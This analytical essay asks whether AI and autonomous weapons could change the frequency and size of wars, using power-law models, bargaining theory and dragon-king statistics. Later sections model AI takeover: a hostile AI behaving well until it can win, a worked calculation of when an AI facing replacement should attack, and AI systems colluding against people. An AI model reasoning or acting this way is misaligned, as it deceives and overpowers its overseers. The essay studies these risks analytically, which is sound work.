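Drones may also be making wounds more lethal. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* reports Ukrainian commanders' estimate that up to 70% of Russian casualties now die, while the Correlates of War coders' rule of thumb implies 25%. If the share rose from 25% to 70% in every war, the same number of casualties would produce 2.8 times as many deaths, and about 73% more wars would exceed any given size in the tail.

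Ground robots mainly make a war easier to continue. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that they had carried out more than 100,000 missions in 2026 by 20 August. In one brigade, about 95% of their tasks are carrying supplies or evacuating casualties, and 2% are combat. When a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, his comrades sent robots to fetch him, and the first six were destroyed. Few commanders would have sent a seventh team of people after losing six, but his comrades sent a seventh robot, which brought him back alive.

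A speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* makes the same point about the robots: "we don't need to feel for them". They also need no food, water or shelter.

So far, the wider use of ground robots has not brought a matching rise in casualties. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that the robots carried out 9,072 supply and evacuation missions in March and 25,143 in August. Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded nearly 34,000 Russians in March and about 32,700 in September. This fits Bidochko's view that the robots do soldiers' work without adding much killing power.

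They could still make the war larger by making it longer. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes machines holding more and more of the front line for an outnumbered Ukraine. A country that can fight on without enough infantry is harder to conquer and has less need to accept a bad peace. In the escalation model, this lowers the ending rate. The war has already lasted more than twice the post-1946 average for interstate wars, but it began before drones dominated the fighting, and both governments have many other reasons to continue.

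Robots can also make starting an attack less risky for the attacker's soldiers. In August 2024, commandos from five Ukrainian units crossed the Black Sea to raid the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. Bidochko writes that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot there, armed with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, and no soldier went ashore. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes an attack in which three aerial drones and two ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad without any Ukrainian troops nearby. Both attacks took place in a war already under way, so they show that a government could strike at less risk to its own people, but not that the lower risk would lead it to start a war.

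### Are cheap attacks likely to cause more wars?

Many scholars believe that wars are more common when attacking is easier than defending. Fearon tested this by comparing how wars were fought in two periods. Between 1648 and 1789, improved fortresses made wars slow and indecisive, and those involving a great power lasted 5.3 years on average. Between 1815 and 1913, the average was about one year, and a single battle could decide the outcome. Attackers had the greater advantage in the second period, yet great powers fought only 4 wars against each other, down from 20 in the first. At the earlier rate, about 14 such wars would have been expected between 1815 and 1913, and the probability of 4 or fewer would have been less than 1 in 500.

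Fearon's explanation is that when a state can win a war quickly, it can also lose quickly. By the nineteenth century, a ruler who went to war risked an enemy army in the capital rather than the loss of a border town, as in the eighteenth. In his example, a state cares more about surviving than about expanding. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, the state should prefer war only if a settlement would leave it less than 25% of its region. If stalemate is as likely as each of those outcomes, war is safer and the threshold rises to about 32%, which shrinks the range of peaceful deals both sides would accept.

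Britain, France and Russia fit this pattern. They fought the most wars after 1815, many in distant parts of their empires where defeat did not threaten their capitals. But the comparison covers only two periods, and the second followed a peace settlement that resolved many old disputes. Fearon himself thinks other causes of war generally matter more than the balance between attack and defence, except in the case of nuclear weapons.

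The effect of AI therefore depends on whether cheap weapons also make war safe for those who start it. Fearon notes that inventions that reduce the burden of war on both sides, such as better battlefield medicine or easier borrowing, could make war more likely even if they favour neither attack nor defence. Drones in Ukraine have so far tended to produce stalemate. Rushton reports that they threaten everything within about 20 kilometres of the front and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. If AI made wars both less burdensome and less decisive, Fearon's argument implies that there would be more wars, and they might be long. If AI instead allowed one side to overrun the other within days, leaders might start fewer wars, but the stakes of each would be higher.

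### Would AI weapons work like nuclear weapons?

Hanson remarks that letting countries have nuclear weapons "can discourage small wars, but encourage large ones". He offers this, without data, as one example of how preparing for small disasters can conflict with preparing for large ones. Nuclear weapons make it much riskier for two nuclear powers to start a war with each other, but once the war has begun, they make it very easy to kill another million people.

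Suppose that nuclear weapons halved the number of wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths and lowered the exponent from 0.53 to 0.43. Wars that killed at least 7 million people would then be about as common as before, and wars that killed at least a billion would be about 64% more common. Decades with fewer wars could therefore still carry a higher risk of an enormous one.

The long peace since 1945 fits the first half of Hanson's remark. But Fearon points out that wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495, and that Europe went from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914 without a serious one. Nobody can test the second half, because no nuclear-armed rivals have fought a nuclear war. "Make possible" may be more accurate than "encourage", since leaders who fear nuclear war have strong reasons to stop a small conflict from growing.

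Cheap AI weapons do not deter small wars the way nuclear weapons do, because a drone raid does not threaten the attacker with the loss of its cities, and the victim may not even know who sent it. Such weapons could make small wars more common, and since governments would still have nuclear arsenals, more crises could carry some risk of nuclear use. An AI weapon that could kill millions of people might deter attacks as nuclear weapons do, but only if rivals knew it existed and believed its owner would use it.

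### Wars between machines

Replacing soldiers with machines could also save many lives. If both sides sent robots to the front, a battle could destroy thousands of them without killing anyone. If machines cut the deaths in every war by 90% and changed nothing else, the number of wars above any given size in the tail would fall by about 70%.

This benefit could coexist with a higher risk of the very largest wars. Suppose that machines cut deaths by nine-tenths but also created the upward drift described above, so that the exponent fell to 0.34. Of 1,000 wars that would each kill at least 10,000 people today, the model gives:

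| Deaths, at least | Today's curve | Fewer deaths per war, but more escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 295 | 213 |
| 10 million | 26 | 45 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 10 |

Wars that kill up to about half a million people would become rarer, and larger wars would become more common. People who judged the new weapons by ordinary wars would correctly conclude that the weapons saved lives, but might not notice the added danger of larger wars for a very long time.

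The calculation assumes that machines would save the same share of lives in the largest wars as in small ones, which may be too optimistic. Once one side had destroyed the other's robots, nothing would protect the people behind the front from its weapons. Whether those people died would depend on whether their government surrendered and the winner accepted. Past wars offer little guidance, because soldiers were dying long before either side was defenceless, and their deaths gave both governments a reason to stop.

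Battle deaths would also become a poor measure of what a war had done. One country's machines could destroy another's, seize its territory and install a new government while killing fewer than 1,000 people in battle, too few for the Correlates of War project to count it as a war. A list of conflicts that recorded only battle deaths would make the world look more peaceful, even if states were losing their independence more often. To compare future conflicts with past ones, researchers will need to record civilian deaths, territory lost and the share of each economy destroyed, and reconstruct the same figures for older wars where records allow.

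## What would more actors do to the largest wars?

Cheap weapons could let more states, firms and armed groups fight. Each newcomer adds possible opponents and routes by which a war can spread, and both effects tend to make wars larger. But if the world's total fighting power stays the same, more actors means less power for each, which tends to make wars smaller.

Doubling the number of actors from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs of opponents from 45 to 190, but wars have not multiplied nearly as fast as pairs. The Correlates of War project counts about two dozen states in 1816 and nearly 200 today, so the number of pairs has grown more than fiftyfold. Clauset's list has 38 interstate wars before 1914 and 57 in the following 90 years, a rise of only half. Most pairs of states have little to fight over, so a new actor adds wars mainly if it brings a new rivalry. *Non-Great-Power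 Conflict and AI Risk* cites research in which about 5% of pairs accounted for a disproportionate share of wars.

### More wars, and a larger worst war

A larger number of wars makes the worst one larger even if the curve of war sizes stays the same. The largest of n wars is typically about as large as the size that one war in n reaches. Setting the power law's probability, (x/x_min)^(−a), equal to 1/n gives

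x = x_min n^(1/a)

With a = 0.53, 1/a is about 1.89, so doubling the number of wars makes the largest about 2^1.89, or 3.7, times as large. The table shows the formula's results for wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, alongside those from the lognormal used earlier, which fits the record about as well.

| Number of wars | Typical largest, power law | Typical largest, lognormal |
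|---|---|---|
| 51 (the actual number) | 12 million | 4 million |
| 102 | 44 million | 9 million |
| 510 | 900 million | 46 million |

A century with twice as many wars carries the same risk of a very large war as two ordinary centuries. Clauset estimated a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War, and doubling the number of wars would raise that to about 68%. This assumes that wars start independently, which might not be true if many governments relied on the same flawed AI model.

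Now suppose that the number of actors doubles while total power stays fixed, and that deaths in a war are proportional to the power of the two sides. Each war then kills half as many people. If the total number of wars stays the same, the number above any given size in the tail falls by 31%, so large wars become more common only if the total rises by more than 44%. If each actor fights as often as before, the total doubles and large wars become 39% more common. If the total grows in proportion to the number of pairs of actors, going from 10 to 20 actors nearly triples the number of large wars.

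### How armed groups merge and scatter

Dividing power limits the size of attacks only while the pieces stay apart. Insurgents often join forces for a large attack and scatter when the enemy closes in. In 2005, Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, in *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*, proposed a model of this process to explain the sizes of attacks within a war. Bohorquez, Johnson and colleagues published a version with two opposing sides in 2009. The basic version works as follows:

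1. An insurgent force has a fixed total strength, divided among groups. A group's strength is the number of people it typically kills or injures in an attack.
2. At each step, one group comes up at random, with a probability proportional to its strength.
3. Occasionally, say one time in 100, that group scatters into units of strength 1.
4. Otherwise it merges with a second group, chosen in the same way.
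5. Every group is equally likely to attack, whatever its strength, so attack sizes have the same distribution as group strengths.

After many steps, the mixture of groups settles down. Let q_s be the share of the force's total strength that belongs to groups of strength s. When scattering is rare, groups of strength s appear when two smaller groups merge, and disappear when they merge with another group themselves. For s of 2 or more, these flows balance when

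q_s = ½ (q_1 q_(s−1) + q_2 q_(s−2) + … + q_(s−1) q_1)

The formula includes a factor of ½ because a group can disappear in two ways, as the first group chosen or as the second. Half the total strength is in single units, so q_1 = 1/2. The formula then gives q_2 = 1/8, q_3 = 1/16 and q_4 = 5/128.

With Q(z) = q_1 z + q_2 z² + q_3 z³ + …, the balance equation becomes Q = z/2 + Q²/2, and its solution is Q = 1 − √(1 − z). For large s, the coefficients of Q fall in proportion to s^(−3/2). Each group of strength s contains s units, so the number of groups falls as s^(−3/2)/s, or s^(−5/2). The density exponent is therefore 2.5, and the tail exponent a is 1.5.

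*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) showed that the exponent does not depend on what makes groups fall apart or how often groups of different sizes do so. Breaking up terrorist cells might therefore do little to change the mix of small and large attacks, while stopping cells from merging could do more. Clauset and Wiegel also point out that nobody has systematically tested the model's assumptions, including that the total number of fighters is constant and that deaths are proportional to group size.

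The way fighters find each other does change the exponent. Huo, Manrique and colleagues (2024), in *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution*, get a = 1.5 when groups can link up at any distance and a = 1.0 when they can link only with neighbours. So long-distance communication makes the largest attacks relatively rarer, as long as groups keep scattering.

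If scattering almost stops, a single giant group suddenly absorbs a large share of all fighters. Several organisations that cooperate reach this point sooner than they would separately. In the model of Huo and colleagues, cooperation multiplies the waiting time by

f / (f + (D − 1)ε)

where D is the number of organisations, f is the rate at which fighters link up within an organisation and ε is the rate between organisations. If three organisations mix as freely with each other as they do internally, the giant group forms in a third of the time. If they mix a tenth as freely, it forms only 17% sooner. What matters is how readily the organisations combine, and their number matters little without that.

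Huo and colleagues fitted this model to the growth of Hamas and Hezbollah communities on the messaging service Telegram. They concluded that a giant group including at least three organisations had formed by 6 October 2023, the day before the attack on Israel. But people joining these communities to follow the news would produce a similar surge, so the model's fit is weak evidence that fighters were merging.

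### From attacks to whole wars

The predicted exponent is close to the average for real attacks. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) analysed 105,685 violent events in 273 conflicts between 1989 and 2016 in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*. The exponent, a, had a mean and median of 1.5, but the middle 95% of conflicts ranged from 0.6 to 3.0. When a is 0.6, a quarter of the attacks that reach a given size also reach ten times that size, compared with one in 1,000 when a is 3.0.

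Some of the variation in exponents may reflect how evenly matched the two sides are. In the two-sided model, a much weaker side keeps losing fights and breaking up, so large battles are rare and the exponent is high. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (Tkacova, Idler and colleagues, 2023) found an exponent of a = 1.54 for Colombia's conflict as a whole, but between 0.92 and 2.28 across its regions in 1989–1999. The paper attributes the differences to the local balance of strength, though it did not measure that balance independently. Moussa Abdou and Johnson found exponents mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 in Yemen and Syria, but the power law fitted poorly in most periods.

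Whole wars have a much smaller exponent than individual attacks, about 0.5 to 0.7, and so a heavier tail. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, tried to reproduce the distribution of war sizes by simulating attacks. They created 1,000 wars, drawing each war's attack exponent from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its number of attacks from a lognormal distribution. They added up the deaths in each war and fitted a power law to samples of 100 totals. The fitted exponents clustered between 0.5 and 0.7, as in the real record.

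The simulated curve is flatter because the wars differ. Some have far more attacks than others, and about one in six has an attack exponent below 1, so its few largest attacks dominate its total. If every war had the same number of attacks and the same exponent of 1.5, adding up the attacks would not flatten the curve. The largest totals would follow that exponent too, because a war would usually become enormous only by including one enormous attack.

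The result therefore depends on how much wars differ, which the simulation assumes but does not explain. Johnson Restrepo, Spagat and colleagues write in *A Computational Science Approach to Understanding Human Conflict* that they tried to derive it mathematically and could not. They also build their simulated wars from attacks typical of insurgencies, then compare them with wars fought largely between regular armies. The simulation shows that the two exponents are compatible, but escalation remains the better-supported explanation for large interstate wars.

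### Which curve would small AI-armed groups follow?

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that the severity of terrorist attacks follows a power law for every type of weapon and at every level of economic development in the target country. The exponent varies, though. In *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, Johnson, Spagat and colleagues cite a much heavier tail for attacks in the rich democracies of the G7 than for attacks elsewhere. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an exponent of about 0.5 for attacks with biological and chemical weapons.

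| Violence | Unit | Tail exponent a | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | Whole war | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Largest civil wars | Whole war | 1.09 | Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky |
| Conflicts since 1989, mostly within states | Attack | 1.5 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Terrorism worldwide | Attack | 1.4 | Clauset and Wiegel |
| Terrorism in G7 countries | Attack | 0.71 | Johnson and colleagues |
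| Terrorism elsewhere | Attack | 1.5 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Biological and chemical terrorism | Attack | 0.5 | *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* |

Figures are comparable only if they count the same unit, such as whole wars. About 9% of interstate wars that reach a given size grow a hundredfold, compared with less than 1% of large civil wars. A world of many small AI-armed groups would probably resemble civil war and insurgency, as long as groups needed many people or machines to do great damage and stronger opponents kept breaking them up.

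AI could undermine both conditions. A government might struggle to scatter a group made up of software and dispersed machines. A few people with an engineered pathogen could kill far more people than a group that small normally could, so attack sizes would no longer follow group sizes.

The exponent a also determines how much additional groups matter. Doubling the number of attacks makes the largest attack only about 59% larger if a is 1.5, but four times as large if a is 0.5. Additional groups are therefore most dangerous when their weapons' effects vary enormously from one attack to the next.

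*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the exponent of 0.5 to attacks that kill more than five billion people. If there is one biological attack a year, and a tenth of attacks of that size would cause extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. That is a very long extrapolation. The paper's example of a large attack comes from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, most of whose victims were injured, not killed. The exponent is a reason to worry about many actors having such weapons, but the extinction estimate deserves little weight.

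### How wars draw in outsiders

The two World Wars became so large partly because they drew in many states. Suppose each actor that enters a war has a 3% chance of drawing in each actor still at peace. Among 10 actors, each of the first belligerents draws in 0.24 others on average, so the war soon stops spreading. Among 50, each draws in about 1.4. Roughly a fifth of wars would still stay small, but most of the rest would involve about half of all the actors.

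The tipping point comes when each belligerent draws in one other on average. There, the number of participants follows a power law with a = 0.5 until it nears the total number of actors. The exponent for war deaths is close to this, perhaps by coincidence, since deaths per participant also vary. Beyond the tipping point, wars either stay small or draw in much of the system, with few in between, as can happen in Cederman's simulation.

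The example assumes that every actor can draw in every other. If each has only a few allies and neighbours, adding actors elsewhere makes little difference. *Partial Shocks on Cooperative Multiplex Networks with Varying Degrees of Noise* notes that allies of allies tend to be allies themselves, and that in many real networks most members have few ties while a few have many. Clusters of allies can contain a war, but one that reaches a power with ties to many clusters can spread much further. A large state or company that armed dozens of small groups could connect otherwise separate conflicts.

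Alliances can also prevent wars by deterring attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. The adversary escalated despite the commitment in 41% of them. Huth studied crises in which an adversary was already threatening to attack, so this figure leaves out adversaries whom an alliance deterred from making any threat.

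According to one theory, a state is also less likely to attack if it trades heavily with its target's allies, because it has more to lose. Earlier research linked such trade to fewer disputes short of war, but Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, found no effect on war itself. Restraints that reduce small clashes may therefore fail to prevent the wars that could become enormous.

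Scholars disagree about whether having more great powers makes war more likely. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that with more powers, each can give less attention to any single rival, which makes a dangerous confrontation less likely. Kenneth Waltz replied that two dominant powers watch each other closely and depend less on allies who might drag them into a war. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder later argued that when there are several great powers, states may tie themselves so closely to their allies that one war pulls them all in, as in 1914, or may leave it to others to resist an aggressor, as in the 1930s.

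Both World Wars began when there were several great powers, and the long peace after 1945 began when there were two. But the modern record contains only one long period with two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it. The record cannot show whether the number of powers or the weapons kept the peace.

### How small wars could feed a great-power war

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes two routes from smaller conflicts to a war between great powers. On the direct route, great powers back opposing sides and end up fighting each other. The paper expresses this risk as a product:

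risk = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_NGPC is the rate of smaller wars, R_inv is the share of those wars in which great powers become involved on opposing sides, R_esc is the share of those that create a serious risk of escalation, and R_de is the share of those risks that diplomacy defuses.

The paper gives no values for these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a decade has 50 smaller wars, rival great powers back opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those become dangerous, and diplomacy keeps 95% of the dangerous ones from becoming great-power wars. The expected number of great-power wars is then 0.05. It would double to 0.1 if the number of smaller wars doubled, or if diplomacy's success rate fell from 95% to 90%.

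On the indirect route, smaller wars raise general tension between great powers, for instance by changing alliances or showing off new weapons that rivals then rush to match. The paper models this by multiplying the rate of great-power crises by a factor, then multiplying the result by the chance that a crisis leads to war. Smaller wars are common now. The Uppsala programme counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946.

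The paper rates it "likely" that great-power involvement and escalation will increase as AI advances, and "somewhat likely" that the ability to de-escalate will decline. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to intervene through a proxy (a local force that fights on an outside power's behalf), and they might hit a rival great power's troops by mistake. The ratings express confidence that each risk will rise, not the size of the rise, and all of them assume that smaller actors obtain capable AI. Proxies can also reduce the danger, because they let great powers compete without fighting each other openly.

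The strongest evidence against the direct route is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The paper attributes this to successful but sometimes precarious crisis management, and cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Those alarms show that nuclear forces were prone to accidents, but they don't show that proxy wars caused the danger.

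The fact that no proxy war led to a war between the superpowers also doesn't show that the risk was small. If there were 50 proxy wars, a risk of up to about 6% in each would still be compatible with that record. In Korea, Chinese and American troops fought each other directly, so if China counted as a great power in 1950, at least one local war did become a great-power war.

### How widely AI capability is spreading

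By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the strongest closed ones. Developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Cheap drones have also spread quickly among armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. According to the paper, human skill in using such weapons has so far spread between conflicts, but knowledge of AI has not.

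Access to an AI model does not make a group a military power. The same paper cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, so even a large state may depend on one supplier. It also cites a 2026 RAND assessment that cheap uncrewed weapons may favour industrial powers that can build them in large numbers. AI could therefore increase the number of actors able to start a conflict while leaving only a few able to sustain a large one.

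Wider access to AI could increase cyberattacks more directly than it increases wars, because a cyberattacker doesn't need an army or a weapons factory. Attackers could combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones.

Cyberattacks can't be placed on the curve of war sizes, because they seldom kill anyone directly and no record ranks them by deaths. Researchers could measure them by money lost or by days without power or hospital care, but an exponent for financial losses would not show how often an attack might kill thousands of people. More attacks should still make the worst one more severe, but nobody can yet estimate how many more people it would kill.

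## Could conflict involving AI be all-or-nothing instead?

Conquerors in past wars wanted taxpayers, workers and recruits, so even a complete victory usually left most of the losers alive. An AI system that could run its own factories, laboratories and weapons would have no such need for people. If it could also defeat all its opponents together, nobody could stop it partway. Conflicts with such a system might do either little harm or total harm, and the power law of past war sizes would then be the wrong model for them.

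*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument about peacetime. Power is widely shared today partly because economies, states and cultures depend on human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and voters can remove a government. These checks may weaken as AI replaces people.

### Why moderate disasters could be missing

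If an AI system attacks before it has a decisive advantage, people might defeat it and shut it down. A hostile system that can plan ahead therefore has a reason to behave well until it can win outright. Waiting would prevent the failed and partly successful attacks that would otherwise cause moderate disasters.

How long an AI system waits to attack depends on what it expects to happen in the meantime. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 42% chance of winning, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably lose. Systems that expect to be replaced soon could therefore cause moderate disasters, unless they also expect their successors to share their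 goals.

AI systems acting together could have the same effect as a single dominant one. Governments might rely on one company's AI to restrain another's. If the systems cooperated against people instead, those governments would lose their defences when they needed them.

The table shows two ways 1,000 AI conflicts with at least 10,000 deaths each could turn out. The first follows the war curve, with a = 0.53 and a hard cutoff at eight billion deaths. In the second, an invented example, 980 conflicts follow a much steeper curve, with a = 1.5, and the other 20 kill everyone.

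| Deaths | War curve | Two humps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 705 | 949 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 208 | 30 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 61 | 1 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 23 | 0 |
| 1 billion to almost everyone | 1.5 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.7 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the smaller conflicts in the second column would think AI conflict is milder than ordinary war. If 2% of conflicts were total, there would be a 55% chance that none of the first 30 was total.

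The war record could not have shown the second hump, which would come from an actor that could both do without human labour and defeat the rest of the world. No actor in the record could do both. The record also could not include a war that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to compile it.

### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette calls events of this kind dragon kings. They are too large for the power law that fits the other events, because a different process produces them. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) gives the example of Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

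The way materials break is a closer parallel to extinction. As a material under stress develops small cracks, the energies of the sounds they make follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than any of the small cracks, and there are no further events to record after it.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) reviews several processes that could produce such events. In one simulation, blocks connected by springs slide across a rough surface. Slides normally come in many sizes, but when the springs are very stiff, the blocks tend to move together, and slides of the whole system become much more common than the power law predicts. Similarly, in experiments on rats, the energy of seizures followed a power law in nine rats given low doses of a drug that causes convulsions. In 19 rats given the highest doses they could tolerate, an extra group of very large seizures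 also appeared.

AI systems that run the same model or share plans could resemble blocks with stiff springs. If so, gradually tightening the connections between them might cause a sudden change in the largest conflicts.

The mathematics of the escalation model can also describe how scientific papers gain citations. A study of 418,438 physics papers found that the number of citations followed a power law up to about 1,500, but a few papers had far more. Random changes dominated the growth in ordinary papers' citation counts, while the exceptional papers' counts grew mostly through a strong, steady upward drift, which corresponds to a large μ relative to v in the escalation model. A conflict could depart from the war curve in the same way if one side's AI kept improving itself and each improvement made the next one easier.

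In most of these examples, the power law still describes the events other than the dragon kings. AI conflicts could likewise come in every size and still include a separate cluster of total defeats. A series of moderate AI disasters would therefore disprove the strict all-or-nothing view but not rule out such a cluster.

Nuclear power may already show this combination. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled the costs of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the later costs had a much heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.55, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs of a separate group of runaway disasters, larger than the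 power law predicts.

Better safety measures may suppress small accidents while leaving rare, enormous ones. Better reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median accident size, so the change may be partly an artefact of reporting. Still, a fall in minor AI incidents would be weak evidence that the worst ones had become less likely.

### How to test for a dragon king

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, devised a test that can detect even one such event:

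1. Rank the events from largest to smallest.
2. Divide each event's size by the size of the next one down, and take the natural logarithm. For the smallest event, divide by the threshold instead.
3. Multiply each result by the event's rank. If every size comes from the same power law, these numbers all have the same expected value, 1/a.
4. Divide the average for the suspected dragon kings by the average for the rest. A ratio far above 1 suggests that a different process produced them.

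By this test, London is a dragon king among British cities, but Germany has none. When only one event is a suspected dragon king and the exponent a is known, the probability that the largest event is at least R times the size of the second largest is R^(−a).

The Second World War killed about 1.9 times as many people in battle as the First, according to the Correlates of War list. If a = 0.53, a gap at least that large would occur about 70% of the time. Testing the two World Wars together against the rest gives a probability of roughly 30%. The World Wars therefore look like ordinary members of the heavy tail. Sornette himself lists war sizes among his examples of ordinary power laws.

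The test is of little use as a warning, however, because the heavier the tail, the more extreme an event must be before anyone can show that it does not belong there. Pisarenko and Sornette report a dragon king when the probability falls below 10%. With a = 0.53, the largest war would have to be at least 10^(1/0.53) ≈ 77 times as large as the second largest. A new war would need about 1.3 billion battle deaths to meet that threshold.

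The result can also depend on which events researchers use for comparison. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, developed another test and applied it to insurance losses from catastrophes. The two largest losses were outliers when they fitted a power law to all the losses, but even Hurricane Andrew and the attacks of 11 September 2001 looked ordinary when they fitted it only to the upper tail.

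More practically, Sornette proposes looking for the process before it produces the event. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that this process may not always be active, which is another reason past data can miss it. Sornette's *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) recommends looking for signs that the mechanism behind events has changed, including in sudden cascades of violence. For AI, such signs might include systems from rival companies coordinating in secret, or one developer's lead growing faster each month.

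### What happens when an AI system crosses a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mathematical model of abrupt change in an AI system, without data. A quantity α represents something like the system's computing power or autonomy. Below a critical value, α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the harm, Y, is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, where it does harm. Perrier argues that for a very large amount of harm, y,

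Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) shrinks towards zero as y grows. The chance of an enormous disaster would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. Developers could limit both by keeping α well below α_c.

The derivation does not support this conclusion. It assumes that harm becomes infinite as α approaches the threshold α_c from above. On the curve Perrier gives for this case, harm is greatest just above α_c and falls as α rises further. An enormous disaster would require α to fall within a narrow band above α_c, and the chance of that shrinks towards zero as y grows.

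In his worked example, a shape called a fold, the distance between the new state and the safe one instead grows with the square root of α − α_c. The harm is therefore small just past the threshold and becomes enormous only if α goes far beyond it.

In both cases, harm above the threshold varies continuously. An all-or-nothing outcome would require harm to jump straight to a disastrous level even when α is only slightly above the threshold. The cusp, another standard shape in the same theory, can produce a jump of at least a minimum size. It is unknown whether real AI systems have thresholds of this kind.

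### Would rivals keep any lead small?

The main reply to the all-or-nothing view is that AI may improve gradually in many places at once. If several companies and governments have similar systems, each can detect and resist an attack by another. An AI system would then gain power in small steps, giving its rivals time to respond. The short lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones makes this more plausible.

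But a short lead in time can mean a large lead in ability. If AI systems double in power every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as powerful as its nearest rival. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as powerful. Progress would be smooth in both cases. The number of rivals also matters little if their systems cooperate against people.

Physical limits make such a lead less decisive than it sounds. A system with 64 times its rival's ability to write software does not have 64 times as many missiles, and factories take time to build. The lead would matter most in conflicts that depend on software or scientific knowledge, such as those fought with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

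### Would AI systems rather compromise?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even powerful AI systems with goals unlike ours would usually prefer trade to war. If AI improves smoothly, there may be a long period in which no system is stronger than everyone else combined. Trying to take over the world would be risky in that period, and a capable system could become very rich by working and investing legally. Humans would be easy to defeat, but they would also pose little threat, so there would be less reason to attack them.

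Barnett adds that AI systems would have their own reasons to protect property. Each would fear theft by other systems and would eventually become obsolete, so by helping to seize human wealth it would weaken rules it might later need. He compares this to societies letting retired people keep their savings even though they no longer work. He doubts that AI systems with different goals would naturally unite against humans, but he does worry that wars between AI systems could kill many people who were not the target.

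Critics reply that a hostile AI system could obey laws only until it could safely break them. A group of AI systems might also respect one another's property while taking everyone else's, as human groups have upheld laws among themselves and denied outsiders their protection. If human labour became worthless, people would have little to trade and would have to live off their capital, which the systems could take.

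Barnett's argument is strongest while war remains risky and expensive for the AI side. In bargaining theory, the largest share of the world's resources that people could keep in a peaceful deal is

1 − w(1 − c)

where w is the AI side's chance of winning and c is the share of resources that a war would destroy. With w = 50% and c = 20%, as in Goldstein's example, people could keep up to 60%. If w rose to 99%, they could keep at most 21%. If war also became so precise that it destroyed only 1% of resources, they could keep about 2%. Compromise may therefore prevent killing without preventing a near-total loss of power.

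### Have partial defeats been common because people were useful?

Another reply is that most wars end in a settlement, and even crushing defeats are rarely total. Paraguay survived the war of 1864–70 as a state, and Germany and Japan recovered after surrendering unconditionally in 1945. A conflict with AI might also end partway. People might recapture the data centres after heavy losses, or an AI system might seize some territory and stop there because it would lose too much by going further.

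The outcomes in these cases depended partly on what the winner needed. The victors of 1945 wanted Germany and Japan as allies and trading partners, and rival powers limited what any one of them could do. Outcomes could be much worse when the stronger side wanted land but not the people on it. In Tasmania, killing, displacement and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about three decades of British settlement. Their descendants survive today, so even this was not an extinction.

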